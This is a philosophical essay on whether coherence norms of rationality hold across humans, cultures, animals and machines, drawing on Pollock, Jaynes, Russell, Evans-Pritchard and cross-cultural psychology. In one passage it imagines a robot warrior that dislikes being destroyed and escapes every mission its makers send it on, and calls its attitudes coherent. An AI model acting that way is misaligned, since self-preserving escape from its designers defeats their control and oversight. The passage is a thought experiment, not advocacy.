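The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, argued that no experiment on reasoning could show human competence to be irrational. Psychologists need a norm to call an answer a fallacy. Cohen held that neither science nor mathematical proof can establish the norms of everyday reasoning, and that their authority comes from organizing people's intuitions about particular inferences into a system. A psychological theory of human competence has to account for the same intuitions, so he concluded that the norms and the competence will agree. On his account, when subjects appear to reason badly, they may be experiencing something like an optical illusion or may lack education in mathematics, or the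 experimenters may have chosen the wrong norm or misapplied the right one.

Cohen also pointed out that the students who do so badly in these experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilization. This is a good reason to doubt that they are hopeless at reasoning in general, but they could still have a few systematic faults.

Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Cohen's paper in 1981 with more than two dozen commentaries, including some by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Peter Wason, whose experiments had prompted much of the debate. Two other commentators, Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett, had already raised a serious problem for this kind of view in a joint 1980 paper. Many people think that after a long run of heads, a fair coin is more likely to land tails. If they still accepted this principle after careful reflection, norms built from their intuitions would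 include it, even though it is wrong. Cohen could answer that people abandon the principle once they consider that earlier tosses don't affect the next one. But that is an empirical claim, which an experiment could in principle refute.

Pollock avoids this problem by definition, since he uses "human rationality" to mean whatever our competence contains. Even if every human accepted the gambler's principle on reflection, we would be rational in this sense, and so would a species whose competence contained the opposite principle. Cohen's argument has the same limit if we extend it to other beings. A machine's intuitions might agree perfectly with its own competence, but this would not tell us whether it reasoned well. (Human cultures may also differ in how they reason, which raises the question of whose intuitions should count.)

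### An agent with one extra rule

Pollock thinks it parochial to judge every agent by human competence. Humans naturally use modus ponens, the rule by which we infer from "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining" that the dam will break. Psychologists have found that we use modus tollens less easily. With that rule, we infer from "if it rains, the dam will break" and "the dam will not break" that it is not raining. Pollock concludes that we evolved with modus ponens built in but not modus tollens, though we can learn it. He imagines an artificial agent that is just like a human except that it has modus tollens built in. The agent does not exactly fit the norms of human rationality, but nobody would call it irrational.

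The example shows that there can be more than one rational way to reason, but it gives no reason to think that coherence norms differ between agents. A human can reach the same conclusion in more steps, by supposing that it is raining, inferring that the dam will break, and noticing the contradiction. Both agents would also be incoherent if they believed that rain would break the dam, that it was raining, and that the dam would not break, even though they avoid or remove this combination of beliefs in different ways.

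Pollock describes what different agents have in common as a cycle he calls the doxastic-conative loop. An agent forms beliefs about its surroundings, likes or dislikes the situation as it believes it to be, and chooses actions to make the world more to its liking. Those actions change its surroundings, and it forms new beliefs. Pollock thinks rationality concerns anything that works this way. A toaster doesn't, but the planning robot does if its goals count as likes and dislikes.

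We can judge the design of such an agent by how well it achieves its purpose, but Pollock denies that any one purpose is privileged. Survival is one candidate, though he considers the spread of genes a more natural choice for living things, and a robot warrior built for suicide missions has neither purpose. But he thinks many different purposes call for the same cognitive features. In a complex and uncooperative environment, an animal and a robot warrior would both probably do better if they could represent the world in a sophisticated way, plan far ahead, and reason both deductively and defeasibly. (Defeasible reasoning reaches conclusions that the agent may withdraw when it learns more.) He bases a generic concept of rationality on this overlap.

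One of Pollock's other examples shows how this might work. If two people you trust equally disagree about whether it is raining, you should suspend judgement. But if you are equally attracted to two meals, you should pick one at random. Otherwise you would end up like Buridan's ass, the donkey in a medieval story who starved between two equally good bales of hay. A robot warrior that hovered between two equally good targets until its fuel ran out would fail in the same way. Being able to break ties helps an agent achieve almost any goal.

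### Do different goals really call for the same norms?

Pollock says that the goals seem to agree, but he doesn't prove it. The features on his list are abilities, so we have to ask separately which coherence norms an agent needs to use them well.

Means-end coherence has the best claim to apply to agents that don't think like humans. If a planning robot can't reach the third floor without scheduling the lift, a plan that leaves out the lift will fail, whatever the robot is going there to do. The case for consistent beliefs is weaker. Contradictory beliefs about the lift could ruin the plan, but contradictory beliefs about a building the robot will never visit do no harm, and looking for them takes time. The case for complete preferences is weaker still, because a robot loses nothing by lacking a preference between two options if it never has to choose between them.

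Different goals can also favour different responses to evidence. Stich describes experiments in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours later. The rats behaved as if they believed the flavour would make them deathly ill. Stich suspects that most illness among wild rats has nothing to do with the flavour of their food. If so, the beliefs rats form in this way are usually false. Forming them could still help rats survive, because avoiding a harmless food is much less dangerous than eating a poisonous one.

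A robot built to discover what makes rats ill would need to treat the same evidence quite differently. The rat and the robot could still both be coherent, since neither needs to hold conflicting beliefs. Agents with different purposes may therefore be more alike in how their attitudes fit together than in how they respond to evidence. Pollock warns against treating true belief as a universal design goal. An agent could believe every truth by believing everything, or avoid every falsehood by believing nothing, but neither policy would help it act.

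An agent may also want something different from what its designers want. Suppose the robot warrior strongly dislikes being destroyed, and whenever its makers send it on a mission, it finds an effective way to escape. If we ask only whether the design serves its purpose, the robot is a failure, yet its beliefs, aims and plans fit together perfectly. Coherence norms concern the robot's own attitudes, so the fact that coherence usually serves a designer's goal does not explain why an incoherent robot would be at fault by a standard of its own.

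### Logic that a thinker may need

In *The Universality of Logic*, Evnine (2001) tries to show, without appealing to design goals, that anything able to do certain basic things must already have certain logical concepts and be able to use them. He is arguing against Cherniak's suggestion that it is an entirely empirical question which inferences a rational creature can make. If Cherniak were right, there could be creatures that did advanced logic but couldn't infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet".

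| What the creature can do | Concept it needs | What it must be able to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a theory, in the sense of having a view about some part of its world | And | "A and B" follows from A and B taken together, and each of them follows from it |
| Make inferences with some understanding | If | B follows from A and "if A, then B" |
| Deliberate between alternatives | Or, in the sense of one but not both | If "A or B" is true in this sense, A rules out B |
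| Deliberate about whether to do something | Not | A and "not A" exclude each other |

Evnine's argument about "and" starts from the idea that a theory is a set of claims. To grasp a set as a set, one must understand that it contains each of its members and that those members are enough to make it up. For claims, Evnine thinks, this means being able to infer each claim from the whole theory and the whole theory from all the claims. His argument about "if" is that a creature that understands an inference sees that the conclusion depends on the premises, so it must be able to infer the conclusion from the premises and this dependence.

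Evnine's list includes modus ponens but not modus tollens, so his view fits well with Pollock's imaginary agent. The last row of the table also comes close to a coherence norm. A creature that understands that "I shall go" and "I shall not go" exclude each other understands enough to see what is wrong with believing both, but it would still need a reason to avoid doing so. Nothing in the table requires transitive preferences or probabilistic credences.

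Evnine argues that a creature has these abilities if it meets his conditions. He relies on readers to find the conditions plausible requirements for rationality, and does not claim to have proved that every rational creature has the abilities. He thinks that, of the creatures we know, almost certainly only reasonably mature human beings meet all the conditions. The planning robot shows how demanding they are. It compares the lift, the ramp and the stairs, selects one and deletes the others, so it treats the options as alternatives, but perhaps without any concept of alternatives. Evnine's argument about "if" may not apply to the robot either, because by "making inferences" he means more than acquiring new beliefs in a way that a calculating machine could model.

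Human psychology also affects which rules Evnine includes. Logicians usually allow us to infer "A or B" from A, but many people reject this inference even after some coaching. Since Evnine assumes that normal adult humans are rational, he leaves the rule out. This is fair if he wants requirements that humans meet. But it means a rule can't count as universal if most humans fail to follow it, even if every other intelligent species finds it obvious.

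### Jaynes's robot

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to get away from human psychology by designing a reasoner from scratch. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, published in 2003 after his death, he imagined a robot that has to judge how plausible claims are when its information is incomplete. He asked what rules we should build into its brain, and set three requirements:

1. The robot represents the plausibility of a claim by a single real number.
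2. These numbers change in ways that agree with common sense. For example, evidence that makes A more plausible makes "not A" less plausible.
3. The robot is consistent. If it can work out an answer in two ways, both must give the same result. It must also use all its relevant evidence and assign the same plausibilities whenever its knowledge is equivalent.

Jaynes followed an argument by another physicist, Richard Cox. Write $(A \mid C)$ for the plausibility of A given information C. To judge "A and B", the robot can first judge B and then judge A on the assumption that B is true. So there is some function $F$ such that

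$$(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = F[(B \mid C),\ (A \mid B \text{ and } C)]$$

With three claims, the robot can group them in two ways. Both must give the same answer, which means that

$$F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z))$$

If $F$ is also continuous and increasing, we can rescale the robot's numbers so that $F$ becomes ordinary multiplication. A similar argument about negation shows that, after a further rescaling, the numbers for A and "not A" must add up to 1. These two results are the product and sum rules of probability. The credences in rain and no rain from the opening section break the sum rule.

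The derivation doesn't refer to human brains, but its requirements are partly human in origin. Jaynes chose them because he thought a rational person who noticed she was violating one would want to change her thinking. This is close to Pollock's appeal to intuition, and the second requirement mentions common sense. The first requirement is open to dispute, because a robot with little evidence might reasonably use a range, such as 0.3 to 0.5, instead of a single number. In 1999, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that an argument like Cox's can fail without further assumptions if the reasoner considers only finitely many claims.

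Jaynes made a strong case that *if* a robot meets certain requirements, its credences must be probabilities. The same holds for a human or an alien, but we still need a reason to think that all of them should meet the requirements.

### What if an agent can't comply?

No physical robot could do everything Jaynes asked of his imaginary one. Even checking whether one's beliefs are consistent can be impossible in practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats Cherniak's example of an agent with 140 logically independent beliefs. An ultra-fast computer would need about 20 billion years to go through all 2<sup>140</sup> combinations of truth and falsity for these beliefs. Checking only the 9,730 pairs would be easy but not enough. In the opening section's example, any two of the beliefs about the great cook and her overcooked eggs can be true together, but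 all three can't. Cleverer methods often avoid going through every combination, but no known method is quick in every case.

Pollock concludes that norms we can't follow don't apply to us. Since the norms of human rationality describe what we know how to do, they can't require us to believe every consequence of our beliefs or to compare every possible action before choosing one. Someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, each between two options, has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible plans for that week. Since no one could compare them all, Pollock recommends adopting a good enough plan and improving it a little at a time.

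If this is right, machines with different limits fall under different norms. A robot that could compare a million plans in a second might have to do so, though a human wouldn't. The underlying principle is that "ought" implies "can". If Beth isn't strong enough to lift a truck off Abe, we don't think she ought to lift it, though perhaps she ought to call for help.

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee deny that this principle holds for belief. In the encyclopedia's extension of one of their examples, Belinda has overwhelming evidence that her son has committed a crime but is psychologically unable to assess it. Her evidence still seems to support believing that he is guilty. On a rival view to Pollock's, all agents therefore share one ideal, which limited agents approximate as well as they can. A reflective adult who checks more of her beliefs than a young child does is closer to that ideal, and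 to that extent more rational, even though neither could check all their beliefs.

The disagreement is partly about what "can" means. The planning robot may be able to repair any one of the gaps in its plans but lack the time to repair all of them. Each requirement to repair a single gap then passes the test, but the requirement to repair them all fails. We can also call a combination of attitudes faulty without blaming the agent for it. A plan that leaves out a necessary step is bad whether or not the robot had time to notice. This supports the opening section's suggestion that agents may share a norm while the allowances for them differ. It doesn't show that all agents share every ideal, since "draw every inference" is, as Hooker's objection to Cherniak suggests, a poor ideal even to approximate.

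### The best program for a given machine

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) describes several goals that the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguished for designers of agents. A perfectly rational agent maximizes expected utility with every action. A calculatively rational agent would eventually work out which action does this, but perhaps too late to take it. A bounded optimal agent does at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources.

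Russell's idea is to look for the best program and not the best individual decision. Let $L_M$ be the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run. If $E$ is the kind of environment it will face and $U$ measures success there, let $V$ be the expected value of $U$ when the machine runs a program $\ell$ in $E$. A bounded optimal program is then

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E, U)$$

A machine can always meet this standard, because the definition considers only programs it can run. But the best of those programs may sometimes leave the machine in an incoherent state. Suppose the planning robot can run either a full check, which finds every gap in a plan, or a quick check, which misses a gap in 5% of plans. On a slow processor, the full check takes so long that the robot misses the lift, and so fails, in 20% of deliveries, while on a fast processor it never misses the lift.

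| Processor | Deliveries completed with full check | Deliveries completed with quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 95% |
| Fast | 100% | 95% |

With the slow processor, the quick check is better, even though it leaves the robot with some plans that can't work. Those plans are still faulty, but the designers would be wrong to have the robot spend the time needed to remove every fault.

Bounded optimality is hard to achieve, so Russell and his colleagues also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if speeding up the machine by some constant factor would let the program do as well as the best one, however complex its tasks became. Small differences in hardware therefore matter less, and the same program could meet the standard on many machines. Designers would still decide what counts as success by choosing $U$. Like Pollock, Russell provides a way to compare agents relative to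 a goal but doesn't say which goal to choose.

### Should machines reason as we do?

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that the norm for artificial agents differs in kind from the norm for people. We judge human reasoning by how people ought to reason, but we want machines to reason as people actually do. AI researchers therefore turn a description of human reasoning into a norm for machines.

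One reason Besold and Uckelman give is that humans are the only commonly acknowledged example of rationality. Another is that people need to understand and predict a machine to work with it. They also appeal to the "uncanny valley", the revulsion people are supposed to feel towards robots that are almost, but not quite, human. They argue that a perfectly rational machine would seem uncanny because people are not perfectly rational, but admit that the experimental evidence for the uncanny valley is inconsistent.

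Their argument applies best to machines that we want to resemble us. They set aside pocket calculators, which we want only to give correct answers, and AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner. The argument also fits poorly with Russell's standard, because the best program for a machine may be nothing like human reasoning. Even when people have to work with a machine, they can understand it without it sharing their mistakes. A doctor may want a diagnostic system to give reasons she can follow, but it doesn't help her if the system overlooks the same symptoms she does. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that people sometimes trust a machine more when it is more human-like, but that a machine that imitates human fallibility can seem untrustworthy.

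Pollock distinguishes between competence and performance, and a designer might copy either. A machine that copied the performance of the students in the card experiment would nearly always give the wrong answer. If Pollock is right about what people know, a machine that copied their competence could find the right answer, though it might need more steps to get there without modus tollens. A designer could save it those steps by building in modus tollens as an extra rule, which would make the machine less like us but no less rational.

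## Does rationality depend on what is normal in a culture or a species?

Some anthropologists and psychologists have argued that cultures differ in how they treat contradictions as well as in what they believe. If so, the norm against contradictory beliefs might bind only people whose culture accepts it. Rationality might also depend on what is normal for a species. Perhaps an irrational mind is one that malfunctions, as a heart does when it pumps too weakly, and what counts as a malfunction differs between species. Either idea would make it hard to see how coherence norms could apply to a robot, which belongs to no species and was not raised in a culture.

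### Witchcraft in the family

In the late 1920s the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande, a people of central Africa. They told him that witchcraft was a substance in the witch's belly that a post-mortem could reveal, and that sons inherited it from their fathers and daughters from their mothers. Since a Zande clan consists of people related through the male line, Evans-Pritchard reasoned that if one man in a clan was a witch, every man in it must be. He reported in 1937 that Azande saw the point of this argument but didn't accept its conclusion. In practice they suspected only a witch's close paternal relatives.

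These four beliefs seem to contradict each other:

1. A man is a witch if and only if his father was.
2. All the men in a clan descend from one founder through the male line.
3. Some men in the clan are witches.
4. Some men in the clan are not witches.

If one man is a witch, the belief that men inherit witchcraft from their fathers implies that his father, his grandfather and the clan's founder were witches too, and therefore that every man in the clan is a witch.

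Azande had some replies. A proven witch's relatives could say he was illegitimate and so not one of them. Azande also thought the substance could stay "cool", or inactive, for a man's whole life. If the fourth belief means only that some men in the clan are not *active* witches, all four beliefs can be true. But Azande didn't work these replies into a theory of inheritance. Evans-Pritchard thought that they had no theoretical interest in the question and that nothing in their daily lives required them to settle it.

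The argument also resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if we repeat this often enough, we have to call a single grain a heap. Most of us accept each step but reject the conclusion, without finding the mistake. If that isn't irrational, it seems unfair to call Azande irrational for refusing to infer, one relative at a time, that everyone in the clan is a witch.

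Evans-Pritchard did not think the Azande were generally illogical. *Synopsis of Winch* quotes him calling their mystical ideas "eminently coherent", and Overing, in *Introduction*, summarizes him as holding that their beliefs obey universal laws of logic but are mistaken.

The philosopher Peter Winch objected in 1964 that even this was unfair. He denied that Azande used their ideas about witchcraft to gain "a quasi-scientific understanding of the world". He thought the European had misunderstood by pressing Zande thought "where it would not naturally go – to a contradiction". Winch held that standards of rationality belong to a form of life, meaning the shared activities in which people use them. On his view, we learn what counts as a good reason in science by doing science, and we can't simply apply the same standards to consulting an oracle.

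One worry about this view is that it could protect almost any practice from criticism. *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a later reply with the same title as Winch's paper, points out that people have defended religion as a "language game" with its own standards of reason. The reply doubts that Wittgenstein, who introduced the idea of language games, would have agreed, and argues that he would have been wrong if he had. Azande also acted on their beliefs about witches outside any ritual. They decided which neighbour was making them ill and asked him to stop, so it is hard to treat these beliefs as unconnected to ordinary claims about cause and effect.

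### What does a shared logic require?

In *Some problems about rationality*, Lukes (1967) compared several approaches to beliefs that look irrational to an outsider. The anthropologist John Beattie treated magic as symbolic. He thought that a magician, like an artist, asks whether he has expressed what needs saying in apt symbolic language, so testing magic as a scientific hypothesis would be as misguided as testing a sonnet that way. Robin Horton instead compared traditional African religion with scientific theory. For example, when healers explained an illness by spirits, they usually also identified the hatreds or misdeeds that had led the spirits to act, and Horton thought these were often plausible social causes of sickness.

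Whether a coherence norm applies to Zande statements about witches depends partly on whether Beattie or Horton is right. A sonnet in which the speaker both loves and does not love someone isn't irrational, and if the Zande statements are like lines in a sonnet, they may not express beliefs at all. If they are more like theories, as Horton argues, they do express beliefs, and the norm applies to them. So Beattie and Horton could agree about what coherence requires and still disagree about whether the norm applies here, because they disagree about which attitudes Azande have.

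Lukes argued that some standards of rationality must be universal. To understand a foreign language, we have to find in it some way of saying "no", and some claims that its speakers accept because of how things are. If people who answered a claim with a certain word generally went on accepting the claim, we would have no grounds for translating the word as "no". So if a people did not use the principle that a claim and its negation exclude each other, we couldn't even report that they believed contradictions. Lukes thought that other standards, such as what counts as a good reason for a religious belief, do depend on context.

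His argument is similar to Davidson's about interpretation and has the same limit. It shows that people can have beliefs only if they reject *most* of the plain contradictions they meet, and the Azande easily satisfied that condition. It doesn't show that the Azande ought to have resolved the remaining problem about clans.

*Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes a choice philosophers seem to face. They can say that Azande follow a different logic, which makes logic relative to culture, or that Azande are irrational, which sounds like imperial arrogance. But we have to choose only if Azande really held contradictory beliefs, and the evidence doesn't establish that they did. They may have held the rule that witchcraft is inherited only loosely, as we might say that red hair runs in a family.

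Winch also gave logic a larger role than his reputation as a relativist suggests. He accepted that a demand for consistency limits what we can recognize as rational in any culture. But he added that to tell what counts as consistent in a particular case, we also need to know how people use the words. Someone who looks out at a fine drizzle and says "it is and it isn't raining" has not contradicted herself, as we learn from the way she and her neighbours talk about the weather. But once we know what she means, whether her claims could both be true doesn't depend on what her neighbours think.

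### Contradictions in Michigan and Beijing

Psychologists have run experiments to look for cultural differences in reasoning. Peng and Nisbett reported the best-known of these in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999). They proposed that Chinese people tend to deal with apparent contradictions by looking for some truth on each side, an approach they called "dialectical", while Americans try to decide which side is right.

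Peng and Nisbett first compared a Chinese and an American collection of proverbs. About 12% of the Chinese proverbs contained an apparent contradiction, such as "Too humble is half proud", compared with under 3% of the American ones. Chinese students at the University of Michigan tended to prefer proverbs with such a contradiction, and American students tended to prefer proverbs without one. To rule out familiarity as the explanation, Peng and Nisbett then showed Yiddish proverbs to 32 Chinese and 34 non-Jewish white American graduate students in the natural sciences. The Chinese students again liked the contradictory proverbs more than the Americans did, and the groups did not differ in how much they liked the others.

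The same 66 students then completed two other tasks. In one, they explained two everyday conflicts and suggested what to do. The researchers counted an answer as dialectical if it addressed both sides and sought a compromise. In the other task, the students chose between a logical and a dialectical argument for the same conclusion.

| Task | Chinese students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical answers about mothers whose daughters reject their values | 72% | 26% |
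| Dialectical answers about students who find that routine work has spoiled the fun of learning | About half | 12% |
| Average preference for dialectical arguments, from 0 to 4 | 2.22 | 1.56 |

The differences over the conflicts are large, but they concern how to treat other people. Thinking that mothers and daughters have both made mistakes doesn't mean accepting a contradiction. The differences over arguments are smaller than the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was just over 1. One of the logical arguments, from Galileo, was that if heavier things fall faster, tying a light stone to a heavy one should make the pair fall both faster and slower than the heavy stone alone, which is absurd. The dialectical argument was that Aristotle had ignored the weather. A student could prefer that argument without believing that anything falls both faster and slower than the same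 stone.

The last experiment came closest to testing what people believe. In it, 102 undergraduates in Michigan and 136 in Beijing read brief research findings on five topics and rated from 1 to 9 how much they believed each one. Some students read one finding on each topic, and others read two that seemed to conflict. The American and Chinese students agreed about which finding in each pair was more plausible. Americans who read both findings rated the more plausible one higher than those who read only that one. Chinese students who read both rated the more plausible one lower, and the less plausible one higher, than those who read only one.

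Peng and Nisbett think that both groups made a mistake. Evidence against a claim should not normally make us more confident in it, and an unlikely claim should not become more believable because we have also read support for its rival. But these are mistakes about evidence, so they concern substantive rationality. The experiment couldn't show that any student was incoherent, because the students who read one finding were not the same students who read two. The findings also did not contradict each other, as Peng and Nisbett say. For instance, one pair reported that female students who smoked were often skinny and that heavy doses of nicotine often led to weight gain, which could easily both be true.

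### Do the differences hold up?

Later researchers have disagreed about how far these results generalize. Friedman, Chen and Vaid (2006), in *Proverb preferences across cultures*, gave Chinese and American participants the original proverbs. Both groups found the contradictory proverbs more likable, wiser and more poetic than the non-contradictory ones. With a second set of proverbs, neither group preferred either kind. The researchers concluded that we should be careful about attributing a taste in proverbs to a difference in reasoning.

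*Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, also from 2006, compared Japanese and French participants and weighed the cultural explanation against an evolutionary one, on which our response to a contradiction depends more on who is telling us what. Both groups showed a similar bias towards their own opinion when someone contradicted it. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015), Hugo Mercier and colleagues tested alternative explanations of two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added a new experiment. The groups behaved similarly overall, and the original differences did not appear. The participants were Chinese and French, though, so this doesn't rule out something distinctive about Americans.

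Other evidence supports Peng and Nisbett. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that it had replicated and extended their core finding, which the review describes as a cultural difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and always changing. *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026) combined 139 studies of 23,629 people in 28 countries. Setionago (2026) reports in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* that South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest scores, although many countries contributed only one or a few studies and most participants were students.

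This second body of evidence is compatible with the failed replications because it measures something else. The 2026 analysis used a questionnaire about how contradictory and changeable people think they are. UC Santa Barbara's example of this attitude is believing that a person can be happy and sad at the same time. Someone may well be both, perhaps when a child leaves home, so the belief breaks no coherence norm. *Counterfactuals, indicative conditionals, and negation under uncertainty* (2017) cites a finding that could help explain the pattern. Easterners were no more dialectical than Westerners when they met contradictory opinions, but were more likely to believe that dialectical thinking is wise.

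The historical evidence also counts against the claim that Chinese thinkers did without a principle of non-contradiction. Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, gives examples of Chinese philosophers who attacked opponents for contradicting themselves and who knew they had to answer such attacks. The ancient philosopher Mo Zi held that two opposed claims could not both be right. According to a Confucian text, someone who wants a thing both to live and to die is confused, which is close to a coherence norm on desires. In the West, the early Christian writer Tertullian declared that Christ's resurrection was certain because it was impossible. Selective quotation could therefore make either tradition look hostile to logic.

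Mercier also discusses the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's experiments with illiterate farmers in Uzbekistan in the 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north were white and that a certain place was in the far north, then asked what colour its bears were. Some replied that they had never been there and couldn't say. Later researchers found that people without schooling could solve such problems almost perfectly once they accepted the point of the task. Luria's farmers may have followed the reasoning but refused to make claims about bears they hadn't seen.

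### What people accept and what coherence is

These findings all concern what people believe, which arguments they like, or when they look for contradictions. To show that coherence itself varies between cultures, we would need to find, for instance, people who believed both a claim and its negation, understood them in the same sense, had both clearly in mind, and felt no pressure to change either belief. Neither Evans-Pritchard nor Peng and Nisbett describe such people. If we did find them, on Worsnip's account we should doubt that they really held both beliefs.

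Even if a society did approve of contradictory beliefs, its approval wouldn't make it possible for them to be true together. Graham Priest, a philosopher of logic, argues that a few contradictions are true, such as the claim that "this sentence is false" is both true and false. If he is right, the norm against believing contradictions needs an exception, but that exception would apply in every culture. Most other philosophers of logic reject his view, and they disagree with him about his arguments, not about what any culture approves of.

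Culture can still greatly affect what it is rational to believe. A Zande child heard about witchcraft from adults she had good reason to trust, and saw them act on it every day. A child in London who came to the same belief without any of this would have much less evidence. The same standard of rationality can therefore support different beliefs in the two places. Culture also influences how much effort people put into checking their beliefs, and a busy farmer may have good reason not to spend time working out the genealogy of witches.

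### Irrationality as malfunction

A biological account could explain why the norms seem to hold across human cultures. As Fink points out, Joseph Raz wrote in 2005 that "rationality consists in part in proper functioning", and that people who don't pursue the means to their ends are malfunctioning in a way we can criticize. T. M. Scanlon similarly suggested that breaking a requirement of rationality shows a functional defect. To apply this idea to other creatures, we need to know what determines how a mind is supposed to function.

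Ruth Millikan's answer in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) was that a trait's proper function is, roughly, whatever earlier copies of it did that explains why there are copies now. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. A trait may rarely perform its proper function. Fertilizing eggs is the function of sperm, even though nearly all sperm fail to do it.

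Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot started from the way we describe living things. When a naturalist says that the cat has four legs, she is describing a form of life rather than counting cats. A three-legged cat doesn't prove her wrong, but it has a defect by the standard she describes. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot argued that we judge human action and reasoning in the same way. On her view, a person who doesn't act on good reasons is defective as a human being, just as a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective as a wolf.

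Both views explain how a standard can apply to a creature that doesn't know about it. But Raz and Scanlon need the standard to match our judgments about what is irrational, and it isn't clear that a biological standard always does.

### Healthy animals with circular choices

Houston, McNamara and Steer argued in 2007 that circular choices can benefit an animal when its best choice depends on its energy reserves. In 2014, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued that natural selection can also favour circular choices when the foods on offer indicate what an animal will find next.

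An example with invented numbers shows how the 2014 argument works. A bird chooses between two of three foods, eats one, and then goes back to searching nearby. Food A gives 5 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, B gives 8 units and takes 3 minutes, and C gives 11 units and takes 5 minutes. B grows only where food is plentiful, so the bird can expect to gain 2 units per minute of searching when B is present, but only 1 when B is absent. The bird does best by choosing the food with the most energy left after subtracting what it could have gained by searching for the time it takes to eat that food.

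| Foods on offer | Gain per minute of searching | Net values | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | A: 5 − 2 = 3; B: 8 − 6 = 2 | A |
| B and C | 2 | B: 8 − 6 = 2; C: 11 − 10 = 1 | B |
| A and C | 1 | A: 5 − 1 = 4; C: 11 − 5 = 6 | C |

The bird chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. It would be less well fed if it chose any other way, so it isn't malfunctioning. Its choices need not be incoherent either, because it always prefers more energy to less. So far, the malfunction and coherence accounts agree.

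Suppose we move the bird to a laboratory where B no longer indicates anything and there is nothing to search for. The bird can learn this, but a fixed mechanism still makes it choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Millikan could say that the mechanism is working just as it did in the bird's ancestors, but in the wrong surroundings. Foot could say that this is simply how such birds feed. Yet if the bird has preferences at all, they now seem to form a real circle. Facts about its species explain why it chooses this way, but they don't make its preferences coherent.

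### An unusual kind of consistency

Human beings can also be coherent in an unusual way. In 2006 Benedetto De Martino and colleagues asked 20 adults to choose repeatedly between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. A participant might start with £50 and choose between keeping £20 for certain and a gamble with the same average value. At other times the researchers described the certain option as losing £30, which leaves the participant with the same £20. People gambled 43% of the time when the certain option was described as keeping money and 62% of the time when it was described as losing money. Psychologists call this difference a framing effect.

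In 2008 De Martino and colleagues compared autistic adults with a control group on a task of this kind. The autistic participants showed a smaller framing effect, so their choices depended less on the wording. Measurements of bodily responses suggested that they also gave less weight to the emotional context. Each group had only about fifteen people, so the result needed confirmation.

Later evidence is mixed. Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017), in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, tested a different effect, in which adding an unattractive third product changes which of two others people prefer. Autistic participants still switched, but less often than controls. In 2022 Taylor and colleagues used a much larger sample to test the broader idea that autistic people think more deliberately and less intuitively than others, and found no such difference.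 This counts against one popular explanation of the framing result, but doesn't contradict the result itself.

If we equated malfunctioning with being unusual, we would have to call the more consistent choosers in 2008 less rational. Millikan and Foot avoid this mistake, since neither thinks that a trait works properly just because most people have it. But they still need to know what our sensitivity to wording is for. It may be a useless side effect, or it may be useful because speakers usually choose their words for a reason. A friend who describes a deal as losing £30 may be hinting that we should refuse it, and a listener who ignored the wording would miss the hint.

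If the useful explanation is correct, someone who is swayed by the wording in De Martino's experiment has a mind that works as evolution shaped it, even though she treats the same £20 as two different things. Someone who isn't swayed departs from the normal human pattern but chooses consistently. We would surely not call her irrational for choosing consistently, even if ignoring hints caused her trouble elsewhere.

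Raz and Scanlon could reply that the function of our capacity to reason, in the sense they meant, is to respond to reasons and keep our attitudes coherent, whatever its biological function is. This gives better verdicts, but we would then be using the norms of rationality to decide what counts as a malfunction, so we could no longer use malfunction to explain why those norms apply.

### Delusions and shared beliefs

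For practical reasons, psychiatrists have had to separate what is normal from what is rational. The American Psychiatric Association's 1994 manual, the DSM-IV, defined a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference, that a person firmly maintains despite obvious proof to the contrary. It made an exception for any belief "ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture", such as an article of religious faith.

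The chapter on psychotic disorders in the DSM-5 of 2013 and its 2022 revision defines delusions differently, as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". In that chapter, culture matters mainly when clinicians judge whether a delusion is bizarre, which depends partly on whether people from the same culture could understand it. But the manual's glossary keeps the older definition with its cultural exception, and the current international classification, the ICD-11, has a similar exception.

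The exception makes sense as a rule for diagnosis. A Zande man who thought that his neighbour had bewitched him had learned to think this way from everyone around him, so his belief was not a sign of illness. If a Londoner with no such background suddenly became certain of the same thing, a doctor would have reason to worry. The two men's beliefs could be equally coherent, but they came to believe in witchcraft in different ways.

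Delusions also vary in how well they fit with a person's other attitudes. In the Capgras delusion, a man may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife, yet make no attempt to find her or call the police. His belief fits badly with his concern for her. Another man believes that spies are listening through his electric sockets, so he covers the sockets, whispers, and moves house. His beliefs and plans may be coherent, but the evidence is against him. A gambler's belief that tails is due after a run of heads fits badly with his belief that the tosses are independent, but it is not a delusion because so many people share it.

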